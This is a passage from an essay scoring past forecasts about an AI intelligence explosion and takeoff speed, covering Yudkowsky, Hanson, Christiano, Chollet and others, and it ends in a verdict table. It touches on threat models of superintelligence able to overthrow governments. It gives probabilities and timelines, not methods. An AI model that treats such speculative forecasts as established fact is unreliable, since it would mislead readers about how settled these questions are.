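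Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. A commenter compares the 44-fold gain in the efficiency of image recognition after AlexNet with the growth in compute used for the largest training runs, which was more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for less than 30 per cent of the combined growth. Recent estimates for language models put that share higher, at roughly 40 to 60 per cent, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. These figures don't show what the best possible program could do on an old desktop, but someone who trusted his guess would not have expected companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips.

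Yudkowsky's predictions about insights held up better than the review suggests. Gundlach and colleagues later traced most of the efficiency gains at large scale to two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla's training recipe. But the transformer's inventors published their idea and competitors adopted it, so this large insight gave no project a lasting lead, as Hanson expected.

Yudkowsky has also claimed credit for predicting that simple systems such as GPT-3 would work across many subjects. The reviewer searched the debate for a clear statement of this prediction and didn't find one. Even so, GPT-3 counts more against Hanson's view than Yudkowsky's, because Hanson thought such breadth needed thousands of well-tuned modules.

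Hanson has not changed his position much. *Foom Update* acknowledged that architecture substantially affected the new models' performance, and observed that the best systems were only slightly better than the second and third best. The leading companies are still close. OpenAI and Anthropic published their solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis less than eleven weeks apart. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, an article from when GPT-3 was in the news, Hanson still thought brain emulations slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first.

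Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, argued that a local explosion is unlikely because it would require three rare things together: very uneven technical advances, technologies that improve many abilities at once, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the first two probably go together. With a 10 per cent chance of each, all three would occur together one time in a thousand if they were independent, but one time in a hundred if the first two always came together. Language models already improve many abilities at once.

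Yudkowsky was mostly wrong about the path to powerful AI, which has required huge budgets and involved several competing companies. His prediction about speed applies to AI that can do all the research itself, so it is as untested as the critics' central claim.

### Christiano's continuous takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in an essay for a position between these two. He expected that before anyone built an AI capable of transforming the world, people would already be using slightly worse ones with large effects of their own. Progress would be continuous but very fast. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

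The record since then fits Christiano's reading better than either of the others. Scaling laws made progress predictable enough for many companies to invest in advance, and their products became useful long before they could replace researchers. But smooth progress so far is only modest evidence about what comes next, because Yudkowsky also expected business more or less as usual until shortly before a takeoff.

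Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's current forecast, which gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, unless companies slow down. If such a system appeared in 2027 and then doubled world output within a year, this would contradict Christiano's main prediction, that output would first double over four years. He would still have been right about the years before the takeoff.

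### Where forecasters disagree now

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, debates Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the estimates of returns to research effort in software. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50 per cent, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

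By the standard applied to the critics, an explosion before 2029 would multiply the odds in favour of Kokotajlo's view over Erdil's by at least 2.5, while no explosion by then would shift them towards Erdil's by a factor of at least 1.6. Neither outcome would settle the argument. Both men think the risk is high enough to need a serious plan.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI is best understood as a potential superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. Kapoor's later work with Kirgis on AI agents supports their doubts about open-ended research. It is less relevant to Patel's argument, which requires only that AI be exceptionally good at improving AI.

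### Scoring the critics

Chollet has revised his opinion of what AI can do. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. He called the result a surprising and important advance, though he didn't consider o3 to be human-level general intelligence. His revised opinion is about AI's abilities and doesn't change his argument about self-improvement.

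The table judges each person on the claims they made at the time, including those who expected a faster takeoff.

| Person | Claim | Finding | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam | AI that designs its successors approaches a ceiling on fixed hardware | Hardware grew every year, and companies pursued strong AI eagerly | Untested, because no AI has yet designed a series of successors; wrong about companies' motives |
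| Walsh | Gains shrink towards a limit, and skill at tasks doesn't bring skill at improving AI | Loss levels off but abilities kept rising, and agents are much better at routine tasks than at inventing methods | Partly supported, because the gap between tasks and invention remains, though it may be closing |
| Allen and Greaves | The growing complexity of theories slows progress towards understanding cognition | Companies built far better AI without a detailed theory of cognition | Mostly irrelevant so far, because progress didn't depend on that understanding |
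| Chollet | Exponential resources bring linear progress, and fixed resources bring stagnation | Progress is linear on Epoch AI's index and exponential in METR's time horizons | Undecided on growing resources, because the answer depends on the scale; untested on fixed ones |
| Felten | The ability to design AI rises only with the logarithm of intelligence | Nobody has measured this relationship well | Untested, though right that Good hadn't proved his case |
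| Hanson | No project outruns the rest, AI needs thousands of modules, and human-level AI is at least a century away | Several companies remain close, using one general architecture, and progress has been far faster than expected | Right so far about competition, wrong about modules and probably wrong about timing |
| Yudkowsky | A few insights let one project take off within weeks, without needing much compute | Progress took enormous amounts of compute, and competitors shared the main insights | Mostly wrong about the path; untested on speed, because AI can't yet do all the research |
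| Christiano | Takeoff is continuous but fast, and output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Investment and abilities rose fairly steadily, but output hasn't doubled in four years | Best fit so far, because useful AI came well before transformative AI; main prediction untested |
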